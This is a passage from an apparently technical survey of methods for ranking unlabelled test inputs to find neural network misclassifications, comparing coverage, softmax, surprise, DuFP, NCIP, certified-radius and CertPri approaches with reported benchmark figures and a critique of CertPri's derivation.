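Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage in software testing, which measures how much of a program's code the tests run. The simplest form, neuron activation coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. A tester can rank inputs by the coverage each achieves alone, or repeatedly pick the input that adds the most coverage to those already picked.

Feng and colleagues point out that coverage often does not distinguish between inputs. One variant counts a neuron as covered if it is among the k most active in its layer, so every input covers the same number of neurons. Inputs can also be picked for the coverage they add, but soon no remaining input covers a new neuron. On a small MNIST network, 22 of the 10,000 test images were enough to reach the maximum activation coverage, so the other 9,978 had to be ordered by other means.

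PRIMA uses mutation, another technique from software testing. It makes many altered copies of each input and of the network, and measures how the predictions change. Li (2024), in *Test Input Prioritization for Deep Neural Networks*, justifies a similar method, NodeRank, on the grounds that an input is more likely to be misclassified if many alterations to the network or the input change its prediction. If 30 of 100 altered networks give a different prediction from the original on one input, and only 2 do on another, the tester would label the first one sooner. Altering the input tests the same kind of stability that a certificate proves, but only at the points sampled.

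### The replication by Weiss and Tonella

Feng and colleagues reported that DeepGini ranked inputs better than coverage or surprise methods. On an MNIST network, its rescaled APFD was 0.984, compared with at most 0.658 for the alternatives. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with their own code. They tested DeepGini against 24 coverage methods, 10 surprise methods and 4 other uncertainty scores on three image datasets and on IMDB film reviews, which the network classifies as positive or negative.

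Randomness in training can change how well a method ranks inputs, so Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each collection. They used two test sets, the original and a harder one that added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. The table gives the average APFD, as a percentage, for some of the methods, first on the original test set and then on the harder one. "Upper activation" is a coverage score that counts the neurons whose output exceeds the highest value that neuron reached in training.

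| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Highest probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4 / 90.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 | not run | 60.4 / 56.6 |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| Upper activation coverage | 51.3 / 70.4 | 49.7 / 59.6 | 50.3 / 49.9 | 51.3 / 50.0 |
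| Neuron activation coverage | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 |

Weiss and Tonella confirmed that DeepGini outperforms coverage and surprise, with large and statistically significant differences. But it was no better than ranking inputs by their highest softmax probability, and they found no significant differences among the softmax-based scores. On IMDB these scores give identical results because, with two classes, they must rank inputs in the same order.

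DeepGini was also much faster than surprise. It ranked an MNIST test set in less than 2 seconds, while distance-based surprise took more than 17 minutes.

The low figures for neuron activation coverage on IMDB are odd, because a score unrelated to errors should have an APFD near 50%. Reversing a ranking turns an APFD of 26.5% into 73.5%, so labelling the inputs with the lowest coverage first would have worked as well as DeepGini. A tester without labels could not have known this, and the better direction changes from one network to another. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li and colleagues report 28.1% for the same kind of score on a collection of encyclopedia entries but 67.0% on photographs of house numbers.

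The replication also corrects one of the original results. Feng and colleagues reported an APFD of 0.023 for the variant that counts the most active neurons in each layer, which is close to the worst possible order. Weiss and Tonella got 0.498, about what we would expect from a score that hardly distinguishes between inputs. The earlier figure probably came from how the program ordered tied inputs.

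An earlier comparison, *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), also favoured simple scores over surprise. Uncertainty scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with misclassification on real data, and about 0.6 when the data included adversarial examples.

Inputs that reveal errors are not always much better than random ones for retraining. When Weiss and Tonella added the top-ranked inputs to the training data, accuracy rose at most about 1.5 percentage points more than when they added random inputs.

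### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

Scores based on probabilities measure ambiguity, meaning how close a rival class comes to the predicted one. Surprise mostly measures atypicality, meaning how far the input lies from familiar examples. Li and colleagues' method, called DuFP, combines the two. It works as follows:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the values in the layer before the output.
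2. For a test input, measure the distance to its k-th nearest training example in each class. A short distance means that the class is dense around the input.
3. Compute an ambiguity score by comparing the density of the strongest rival with that of the predicted class, taking into account how common each class is.
4. Compute an atypicality score, which is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.
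5. Take the logarithm of both scores, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and add them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Suppose all classes are equally common. One input is 0.2 from the predicted class and 0.4 from its rival, and another is 0.6 and 1.2 away. They are equally ambiguous, because each is half as far from the predicted class as from the rival. But the second is more atypical, so DuFP ranks it higher.

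Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image and two text collections, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version. In the adversarial versions of the image collections, half the images are ordinary and half were altered by one of five attacks. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. The table compares its APFD with DeepGini's, in per cent.

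| Collection | Clean: DeepGini / DuFP | Corrupted: DeepGini / DuFP | Adversarial: DeepGini / DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 / 87.5 | 54.8 / 55.9 | 51.6 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 / 78.8 | 70.1 / 72.5 | 49.6 / 55.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.7 / 90.9 | 87.8 / 90.0 | 50.3 / 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 / 87.4 | 86.0 / 86.6 | 84.3 / 85.1 |
| AGNews (news articles) | 85.1 / 86.3 | 73.2 / 74.8 | 75.8 / 76.5 |
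| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 90.7 / 95.6 | 80.7 / 81.8 | 82.7 / 84.7 |

On clean data, the gain over DeepGini ranges from 0.5 to 4.9 percentage points and averages 2.4. On corrupted data, it averages 1.5 points. The large gains are on three of the adversarial collections, where DeepGini did little or no better than a random order.

Four years after Weiss and Tonella's study, the other methods designed for ranking, including CertPri (discussed in its own section below), did no better overall than simple scores. PRIMA ran only on the three smaller image collections. It beat DeepGini on all three adversarial versions and on clean Fashion-MNIST, but on clean CIFAR-10 it scored 70.0% to DeepGini's 77.2%. PRIMA took 30 to 71 minutes per collection, while the simple scores took less than a tenth of a second once the network's outputs were available. DuFP took from 11 seconds to 19 minutes.

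Li and colleagues' figures for surprise, mostly near 50%, understate how well it works. They sorted the surprise values into buckets and ranked inputs by how many new buckets each one covered. This discards most of the information about which inputs are most surprising. Weiss and Tonella had already found that ranking directly by surprise value usually works better.

### Using disagreement between stages of training

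The other 2026 method compares the network with earlier versions of itself. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is based on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training, in which the hidden values for each class gather around a single point and the directions of the classes spread out evenly. Liu and colleagues expect predictions for easy inputs to be stable across versions with this structure, and predictions for error-prone inputs to vary.

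NCIP measures how evenly the class directions are spread in each checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. It then selects 30 checkpoints that differ as much as possible in this respect, always including the final one. For each test input, it computes the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between each selected checkpoint's probabilities and the final network's. If an earlier checkpoint gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the final network gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the distance is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.3. NCIP averages these distances, puts the average and the probability margin on a common scale, and adds them.

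The method is less closely tied to neural collapse than its name suggests. It can choose from the last 90% of checkpoints, which in a run of 100 passes through the training data means any from the 11th pass onwards. On one CIFAR-10 network, the distances alone, without the special checkpoint selection or the margin, gave the same RAUC as the full method. The selection did help find a wider variety of errors on harder image collections.

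Liu and colleagues tested 14 networks on five image and two text datasets. NCIP had a higher RAUC than DeepGini on 13 of them, with a median gain of about 0.016. On the CIFAR-10 network just mentioned, NCIP scored 0.952 and DeepGini 0.942. The largest gain was on a transformer for IMDB, where RAUC was 0.725 with DeepGini and 0.844 with NCIP. The gain can be larger when only a limited number of inputs can be checked. On another IMDB network, RAUC-500 was 0.496 with DeepGini and 0.704 with NCIP.

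NCIP requires saved checkpoints, which a tester given only the finished network will not have. DuFP requires the training data and access to the network's hidden layers. A simple score requires only the output probabilities.

Neither paper tests the other's method, and each was written by the developers of the method that did best in it. Li and colleagues also used a single pretrained network for each collection, so their results don't show how much the rankings would vary with training. DeepGini's early results are a reason for caution, because its advantage over coverage was replicated but its formula was no better than the simplest alternative.

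### Confident errors

All the simple scores rank an input near the bottom if the model assigns nearly all the probability to one class, even if that class is wrong. Such confident errors can occur far from any decision boundary. In the first section's toy example, the margin 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8 grows without limit as x₁ increases, so the model can assign a class probability close to 1 to an input unlike anything in the training data.

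Atypicality helps find errors of this kind, but not all confident errors. An input can lie among many training examples of the wrong class, with no competing class nearby, and DuFP would rank it low on both measures. NCIP could still find it if the prediction changed during training, but not if the network made the same mistake with the same confidence at every selected checkpoint.

Corrupted inputs make ranking harder, but part of the resulting drop in APFD comes from lower model accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, Weiss and Tonella's harder test set lowered DeepGini's APFD by 14 points, but it also lowered accuracy from about 90% to 72%, which reduced the best possible APFD by about 9 points. On MNIST, DeepGini's APFD fell by more than 10 points and the best possible value by less than 3, so most of that drop reflects a worse ranking.

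An adversarial example's rank depends on how the attack works. Weiss and Tonella argue that most attacks make the smallest change that alters the prediction, which leaves the original class almost as probable as the new one. If the attack stops when the wrong class leads by 0.51 to 0.49, the DeepGini score is about 0.50, the highest possible with two classes, and the input goes to the top of the ranking. If the attack continues until the wrong class has a probability of 0.99, the score falls to 0.02 and the input goes to the bottom.

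This may explain much of the disagreement between published results. Feng and colleagues added adversarial examples to the MNIST test images and reported a rescaled APFD of 0.991 for DeepGini. Weiss and Tonella considered this an unfair advantage and used corrupted inputs instead. Some of Li and colleagues' attacks continue after the prediction has changed, and DeepGini did no better than random on their CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The ceiling on APFD cannot explain DeepGini's result on SVHN, because DuFP scored 65.8% on the same images.

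Liu and colleagues' adversarial test set contains only attacked images, so the task is to find the ones on which the attack succeeded. The average RAUC was 0.834 for a random order, 0.895 for DeepGini and 0.937 for NCIP. TDPR, which learns to rank inputs from how their predictions developed during training, had the highest average, at 0.946. Over the first 500 inputs, DeepGini (0.964) did about as well as NCIP (0.962) and TDPR (0.966).

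All these attacks were designed to change the network's prediction, not to lower an input's rank. An attacker who knew the tester was using DuFP could also try to move the input's hidden values close to those of training examples from the wrong class, which would lower both its ambiguity and its atypicality. Li and colleagues did not test such an attack, so DuFP's lead on adversarial images may not hold against one.

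## What a certificate can and cannot tell a tester

The simplest way to use certificates for test selection is to compute a certified radius for every unlabelled input and label the inputs with the smallest radii first. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) relates the certified radius to the distance to the closest decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. If errors cluster near these boundaries, inputs with small radii should be more likely to be misclassified.

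There is good reason to expect misclassified inputs to cluster near the network's decision boundary. Suppose each input is a single number, the true class is A above 0 and B below it, and the network has learned to switch at 0.1. Every error lies between 0 and 0.1, so no misclassified input has a robust radius above 0.1. If the test inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, 5% of them are errors. The inputs within 0.1 of the network's boundary make up 10% of the pool and include every error, so a tester who labels only those inputs will find that half are misclassified.

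Certified radii could also help testers find errors that they would miss by looking at the network's probabilities. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 5 at one input, giving the predicted class a softmax probability of 0.993, but the margin falls by 100 per unit of distance, so the boundary is only 0.05 away. At another input the margin is 1, giving a probability of 0.73, and falls by 2 per unit, so the boundary is 0.5 away. Ranking the inputs from least to most confident would put the one closer to the boundary last, while ranking them from nearest to farthest would put it first. Whether certified radii capture this difference in slope depends on the certification method.

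### Radii that repeat a simpler score

Certificates that use one global Lipschitz constant for all class pairs rank inputs in the same order as their margins. In the example above, the constant must be at least 100 because the margin falls that fast somewhere. With a constant of 100, the certified radii are 0.05 and 0.01, which puts the two inputs in the wrong order.

The tester doesn't even need the raw scores to get this ranking. If a network applies softmax directly to its scores, each probability is proportional to e raised to the class score, so

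m = ln(p₁/p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. For the probabilities (0.52, 0.48, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) from the previous section, p₁/p₂ is about 1.08 and 3, so the certificate ranks (0.52, 0.48, 0) as more fragile. The probability margin gives the same order here, and DeepGini gives the opposite one. With only two classes, the certificate ranks inputs exactly as all the softmax scores do.

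A certifier that computes a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes can rank inputs differently from their margins. An input with a margin of 1 over a rival class and a constant of 2 has a certified radius of 0.5, while one with a margin of 0.8 and a constant of 1 has a radius of 0.8. But the constant is the same for every input with the same predicted class and rival, so it gives no information about the region around a particular input.

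With randomised smoothing at fixed settings, ranking inputs by certified radius likewise amounts to ranking them by votes. The votes contain information that the margin lacks, because they depend on the base network's answers at many points around the input, but a tester can count them without computing a certificate.

Converting votes into radii also loses some of the ranking. All inputs with unanimous votes tie at the maximum radius, but this does little harm because a tester would label them last anyway. Ties at the low end matter more. If the top class gets 45% of the votes on one input and 30% on another, the usual certifier abstains on both, although a tester could still rank them by vote share.

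Ranking by votes also takes much less computation than certification. With 100 copies, a vote share of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.7 in most cases. Used this way, smoothing is much like the mutation methods in the previous section.

### What local bounds add, and how they can reverse the order

Interval bounds, linear relaxation and exact verification analyze the region around each input, so they can detect differences in slope that a global constant misses. The worked network, whose margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, shows the benefit and the risk of this local approach. The table compares the inputs A = (1, 0.5), B = (0.2, 0.6) and C = (−1, 0) under the ℓ∞ norm. The network predicts the other class at C, so the margin for C is that class's lead.

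| Input | Margin | Robust radius | Interval radius | Linear relaxation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.383 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

C is the most robust of the three, even though its margin is by far the smallest, because both neurons stay off for any change smaller than 0.5. Both local methods detect this and give C its full robust radius.

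Interval bounds, however, put A and B in the wrong order. A has the larger robust radius but the smaller interval radius, so a tester using interval radii to look for fragile inputs would check A before B. The bounds are looser at A than at B. At A, the interval bound falls at twice the true rate from the start, because it does not account for the cancellation of x₁. At B, the second neuron is off for changes of up to 0.2, so the bound falls at the true rate up to that size and at twice that rate beyond it. The interval radius is therefore 50% of the robust radius at A and 79% at B.

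Linear relaxation keeps enough of the cancellation to rank all three inputs correctly. The margin also ranks A and B correctly, so a tester who replaced it with interval radii would do more computation and get a worse ranking of these two inputs.

Certified radii can reverse the order of two inputs only if their robust radii are fairly close. For example, a method that always certifies at least half the robust radius cannot reverse two inputs whose robust radii differ by more than a factor of 2. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared certified radii with exact robust radii on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. Apart from inputs with a certified radius of zero, the certified radii were between 44% and 100% of the robust radii. Any two of these inputs therefore keep their order if their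 robust radii differ by more than a factor of about 2.3.

That result may not hold for larger networks. Liu and colleagues could not compute exact radii for a convolutional MNIST network even after several days, so they could not determine how loose the certified radii were.

### Errors far from any boundary

A tester guided by robust radii could miss some errors even if the radii were exact, because misclassified inputs can have large radii. In the example with single numbers, suppose the true class is also B between 0.8 and 0.85, but the network predicts A there. These inputs are at least 0.7 from the network's boundary. A tester who labels the inputs with the smallest radii first would reach them only after labelling 70% of the pool. A better verifier would not help, because the radii are already correct.

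An attacker can also create such errors on purpose. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack, which produced the wrongly labelled but certified images described in the first section, searches for a change that makes the network give the same wrong answer throughout a region. Against a smoothed classifier, it lowers the average loss for a chosen wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the network assigns most of them to that class. The change can be large and still hard to notice, because the attack penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in overall colour, and keeps the changes to the red, green and blue values similar.

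On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for natural images. The attacked images' radii were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.005. In a mixed pool sorted from smallest radius to largest, most of the natural images would therefore come before the attacked ones. The attack may have done worse on ImageNet partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per image there instead of all 999.

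The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training that combines interval bounds with linear relaxation. On nine small CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an average of 27.9% of natural images were classified correctly and certified, while 33.1% of attacked images were misclassified and certified. A tester who took certification as a reason not to label an image would have missed these errors. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the general point that adversarial examples can also have certificates, so a certificate alone cannot distinguish them from clean inputs.

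Such an attack has to target the certificate. When Ghiasi and colleagues aimed only for a wrong prediction, the same networks gave the resulting images weaker certificates. Ordinary adversarial examples often have small certified radii because many attacks stop just past the decision boundary. On the small MNIST network with three hidden layers, Liu and colleagues found an average certified radius of 0.0227 for correctly classified inputs and 0.0020 for examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change.

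The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of fixed size, so its examples can end up well past the boundary. With a step of 0.1, their average radius on the same network was 0.0091. On a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy, it was 0.0017, the same as for correctly classified inputs. Ranking by radius would probably have missed many of these examples.

### The measured link between radius and error

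Among ordinary inputs, misclassified ones tend to have smaller certified radii. Liu and colleagues compared ten correctly classified and ten misclassified test inputs on each of 34 small networks, 31 for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. On every network, the average radius was larger for the correctly classified inputs, by a factor ranging from 1.6 to more than 4. Ten inputs of each kind is a small sample for one network, but the result held on all 34, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

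Their aim was to reject doubtful inputs while a network is running. A rejection threshold works like a ranking with a cut-off, so the results also apply to test selection. On a convolutional MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.62%, they tried several thresholds on 100 correct and 100 misclassified inputs:

| Certified radius below | Share of correct inputs | Share of misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|
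| 0.006 | 0% | 49% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% |
| 0.016 | 24% | 100% |

At this accuracy, a test set of 10,000 images contains 138 errors. If the same shares held for the whole set, a tester could label the roughly 400 images whose radius is below 0.010 and find about 104 of the errors. That is about one error for every four labels, compared with one for every 72 with random selection.

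These results are less impressive because confidence scores also do well on the same task. Interpolating between the thresholds that Liu and colleagues tested gives an APFD of about 97%. In Weiss and Tonella's replication, DeepGini, an ordinary softmax score, averaged 98.2% on MNIST. The networks were different, so this doesn't show which method is better, but it shows that a softmax score can separate MNIST errors about as well.

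For another baseline, Byun and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in a compatible format. Ranking the test images by the entropy of the softmax probabilities gave a RAUC of 0.948 on the most accurate network and 0.879 on the least accurate, which classified only 73% of the images correctly. A perfect ranking would therefore have improved on entropy by only 5 to 12 percentage points.

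Liu and colleagues compared certified radii with CLEVER, which estimates the radius by sampling gradients, and found that CLEVER scores separated correct inputs from the others less clearly. This suggests that bounding the whole region can rank inputs better than sampling it, at least on small networks where the bounds are fairly tight. They did not compare certified radii with softmax scores or margins.

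### Does the radius add anything to confidence?

Radius and confidence are related, so a link between small radii and errors could just reflect low confidence. In *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the two are related on 12 MNIST networks by comparing DeepGini scores with radii from three programs. ERAN, the verifier that Liu and colleagues used, computes sound bounds. DeepPAC, Li and Sun's own program, fits a linear function to the network's outputs at random points around an input and derives a radius with a statistical guarantee. PROVERO uses a statistical test that allows the prediction to change at a small share of the points within the radius.

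The correlation between ERAN's radii and the DeepGini scores ranged from −0.27 to −0.73, depending on the network. It is negative because a high DeepGini score means low confidence. Even the strongest correlation leaves almost half the variation in radius unexplained. The unexplained part could contain useful information about local slopes, or it could come from bounds that are looser on some inputs than on others. Li, Sun and colleagues did not test whether this unexplained part helps predict errors.

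DeepPAC's strong correlation with DeepGini on robustly trained networks was taken as evidence that DeepPAC's radii are good. For test selection, a very strong correlation would be a disadvantage, because a radius that ranked inputs exactly as DeepGini does would add nothing. PROVERO's correlation reached −0.82 on one network, although its radii were usually far larger than the distance at which an attack succeeded. A radius can therefore correlate closely with confidence and still be a poor estimate of the robust radius.

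*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) tested radius and confidence as error detectors on the same networks. It estimated the radius with attacks instead of certifying it. Its main method computes one gradient to choose a direction, then uses binary search to find how far the input must move that way to change the prediction. This estimate can be larger than the robust radius because the closest boundary may lie in another direction.

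The table shows their results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correctly classified input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen misclassified one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

| Dataset | Network | Highest softmax probability | Estimated radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | WideResNet-28 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
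| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | WideResNet-28 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

The radius did better on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100, and worse on ImageNet. All five networks were specially trained to move the boundary away from correctly classified training images and closer to misclassified ones. This ought to favour the radius, so its worse result on ImageNet is stronger evidence against it. Poor estimates might explain part of that result. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, replacing the single gradient with a stronger, multi-step attack raised the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.965. Yan and Weng do not report the same comparison for ImageNet.

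The stronger attack processed only 9 images per second, compared with 952 for the softmax score. A faster method, which extrapolates the class scores along a straight line, processed 825 images per second and still had an AUROC of 0.957. A rough estimate of the radius was therefore almost as useful as a careful one for finding errors on this network.

Yan and Weng checked whether the radius can reveal overconfident errors by repeating the test using only predictions with a softmax probability above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, every score became worse at detecting errors, but the radius worsened less than the others. We would expect this if some confident errors lie on steep slopes close to a boundary, as in the example with margins of 5 and 1.

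The test controls for confidence only partly, because predictions above a threshold can still differ in confidence. It also compares the radius with scores based on softmax probabilities rather than directly with the margin. A full control would compare inputs with equal margins, or check whether a model that predicts error from the margin improves when the radius is added. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yan and Weng report such a test, so their results don't establish that the link between radius and error remains after controlling for the margin. For certified radii, differences in looseness between inputs could also cancel an advantage as small as the one on CIFAR-10.

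Making a network more robust doesn't reliably make its radii better at revealing errors. On one network, Yan and Weng found that adversarial training multiplied the median radius by 3.7 for correct inputs and by 2.9 for misclassified ones, but the radius's AUROC stayed at about 0.83. But on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, it raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955. How well the radius ranks inputs depends on how much the radii of correct and misclassified inputs overlap, and larger radii can overlap just as much as smaller ones.

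### Skipping tests that a certificate already covers

Testers can use certificates more directly to decide which tests to leave out. They often generate variants of an input, for instance by adding noise or changing the brightness. Byun and colleagues explain that the expected answer for a variant usually comes from a known relation to the original. A common assumption is that a small change leaves the true class the same. If the variant also lies within the certified radius, the network's prediction stays the same too. The network is then right on the variant exactly when it is right on the original, so testers don't need to run the variant.

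A certificate also lets a tester avoid a misleading count of failures. If the original input is misclassified and a tester generates 1,000 variants within its certified radius, all 1,000 will fail, but they repeat one known error.

Skipping variants mainly saves computation, because variants take their expected answers from the original and need no new labels. There is a net saving only if the certificate takes less computation than testing the variants it covers. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certificate comes with the ordinary prediction, so every skipped variant saves computation. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs of the network, so a successful certificate has to cover more than two variants. If testing a smoothed classifier on one variant takes 100 noisy copies, a smoothing certificate that uses 100,000 copies has to cover more than 1,000 variants.

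The savings also depend on how the variants differ from the original. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers any uniform brightness change of up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale, so a tester can start with a change of 9 steps. An ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 covers a uniform brightness change of just under 2 steps. Neither certificate would cover most rotations of a photograph.

Natural test images are usually much too far apart for one image's certificate to cover another. If the colour values of two CIFAR-10 images differ by a root mean square of just 10 steps on the 0–255 scale, the ℓ2 distance between the images is 10 × √3,072/255, or about 2.2. That is about five times the largest radius in the LipNeXt results, 108/255, and two photographs of different objects would normally differ by far more than 10 steps. ImageNet radii are larger, but the images also have more values, so an ℓ2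 radius of 3 allows a root mean square difference of only about 2 steps.

The gap is even wider under the ℓ∞ norm, where a single very different pixel can put an image outside the perturbation set. On Liu and colleagues' convolutional MNIST network, the average certified radius of correctly classified inputs was 0.0175, or about 4.5 steps. Two people's handwritten sevens almost always have a pixel that is ink in one image and background in the other, so the distance between them is close to 1, more than 50 times that radius. A certificate for one natural image therefore almost never makes another image redundant as a test, unless the two are nearly identical.

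## CertPri, a test ranking method that claims a guarantee

In *CertPri* (short for "certifiable prioritization"), Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023) try to base a test ranking on a formal guarantee. A certified radius concerns how far an input can move before its prediction changes. CertPri instead considers how far an input must move before the network becomes much more confident in the class it already predicts, a distance the paper calls the movement cost. The method uses a derived lower bound on this distance, estimates the bound for every input, and puts the inputs with the smallest estimates first for labeling.

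### Movement cost

The target of the movement is the "class centre". The term suggests a typical member of the class, but here it is a probability, and each input has its own. If the network gives its predicted class a softmax probability of p, the centre is

min(p × [1 + ln(1 + p)], 1).

For p = 0.5, this is about 0.70. The movement cost is the size of the smallest change to the input that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.70. (The paper's title places this movement in feature space, but the definition measures the change to the input itself.)

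Zheng and colleagues expect misclassified inputs to have low movement costs. They argue that such an input usually has features of several classes, none of them clearly dominant, so a small change can strengthen the features of the predicted class and move the input to that class's centre. A correctly classified input already has mostly the features of one class and is stable, so moving it further takes a larger change.

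They first checked this idea on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, sorted into ten bands by top probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). For each photograph, they used an iterative search to find the change that would raise its probability. The size of that change differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷).

Comparing inputs of similar confidence partly controls for confidence, which the studies of certified radii in the previous section did not do. But the bands are wide, so errors may still have lower probabilities than correct predictions in the same band, which also changes how far they have to move. A p-value from thousands of images doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to improve a ranking.

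### From a lower bound to a ranking

An iterative search gives no guarantee, so Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a Lipschitz bound. Let h(x) be the gap between the centre and the probability of the predicted class. If h has a Lipschitz constant L, the argument that turns a margin into a certified radius shows that the gap stays above zero while the change to the input is smaller than

h(x)/L,

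which is the lower bound on the movement cost. (As printed, the theorem has the input reaching the centre after every change within the bound, but the proof establishes the opposite.)

Nobody can easily compute L for a large network, so CertPri estimates it from sampled gradients, much as CLEVER does. With the settings in the paper, the procedure for each input is as follows:

1. Pick ten random points near the input, within an ℓ2 distance of 4% of the largest input value. Compute the gradient of h at each and record the largest gradient norm.
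2. Do this six times to get six maxima.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of L.
4. Divide h(x) by this estimate to get the input's score.

The tester then sorts the inputs from the lowest score to the highest. CertPri uses 60 gradients per input, while CLEVER uses 512,000 for each rival class. Using fewer gradients makes CertPri far quicker but leaves only six numbers for fitting a three-parameter distribution.

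If a tester can see only the network's outputs, CertPri estimates the gradients from them. Zheng and colleagues also define a centre for regression networks, which predict a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a class.

### What the score measures

The gap doesn't fall steadily as confidence rises:

| Top probability | Centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
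| 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks at about 0.34 when the top probability is 0.66, where the centre reaches its ceiling of 1, and then shrinks to zero as the top probability rises further. So if L were the same everywhere, CertPri would rank an input with a top probability of 0.99 ahead of one at 0.5, which is the reverse of the order any confidence score gives.

L is not the same everywhere, and for confident predictions it largely cancels the gap. Let s be the rate at which the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), change with distance. The probability then changes at the rate p(1 − p)s. Above p = 0.66 the gap is 1 − p, which changes at the same rate. If the sampled region is small enough for this rate to be nearly constant, the score is

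(1 − p)/(p(1 − p)s) = 1/(ps).

As p rises from 0.66 to 1, 1/p falls only from about 1.5 to 1, so the score depends mainly on s. CertPri therefore ranks inputs highest where the log-odds change fastest.

That can be useful, as the two-class inputs compared in the previous section show. The first has a margin of 5 that falls by 100 per unit of distance, and the second has a margin of 1 that falls by 2 per unit. With two classes, the log-odds equal the margin, so their CertPri scores are about 0.01 and 0.68. CertPri ranks the first input as more suspect. Ranking by distance to the boundary gives the same order, but ranking by confidence reverses it.

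But most of the margin does not affect the score. A third input with a margin of 5 that falls by only 2 per unit is 2.5 from the boundary, while the input with a margin of 1 is 0.5 away. The third input's score is about 0.50, so CertPri would label it before the input with the score of 0.68. A low movement cost is therefore a different property from a small robust radius, and certifying one does not certify the other.

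All this assumes that the program uses the fitted distribution correctly, but the algorithm as printed does not. The formula that Zheng and colleagues give for the distribution applies to a standardised variable, (g − u)/σ, where g is the gradient norm and u and σ are the distribution's location and scale. For a Weibull distribution, the shape parameter ξ is negative, and the upper limit of the standardised variable is −1/ξ. The corresponding limit for the gradient norm is u − σ/ξ, but the printed algorithm divides the gap by −1/ξ instead.

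Suppose the fit around one input gives u = 2, σ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.5, and the fit around another gives u = 20, σ = 1 and the same ξ. The estimates of L should be 2.2 and 22, but the printed algorithm divides both gaps by 2. It therefore ignores the size of the gradients and uses only the gap and the shape of the distribution. When the shapes are similar, it would rank the most confident predictions first. On an accurate network most of these are correct, so the ranking would be very poor. The published results are much better than that, so the program probably restores the location and scale, a step the printed algorithm omits.

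### Whether the bound guarantees anything

Even with the scale restored, Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER applies to CertPri too. Its value for L comes from sampled gradients and can be too low, so the score is an estimate rather than a certificate. CertPri also has no equivalent of CLEVER's rule that a score cannot exceed the sampling distance.

A sound bound on L would not be enough to make the guarantee useful, because h(x) in the proof depends on the current probability, so the centre rises as the probability rises. At p = 0.5 the centre is 0.70, but when the probability reaches 0.70 the centre is 1. The two are equal only when the probability is exactly 0 or 1, which softmax never produces from finite scores. No change of any size therefore brings an input to its centre, so the lower bound is true but would still be true if it were a thousand times larger.

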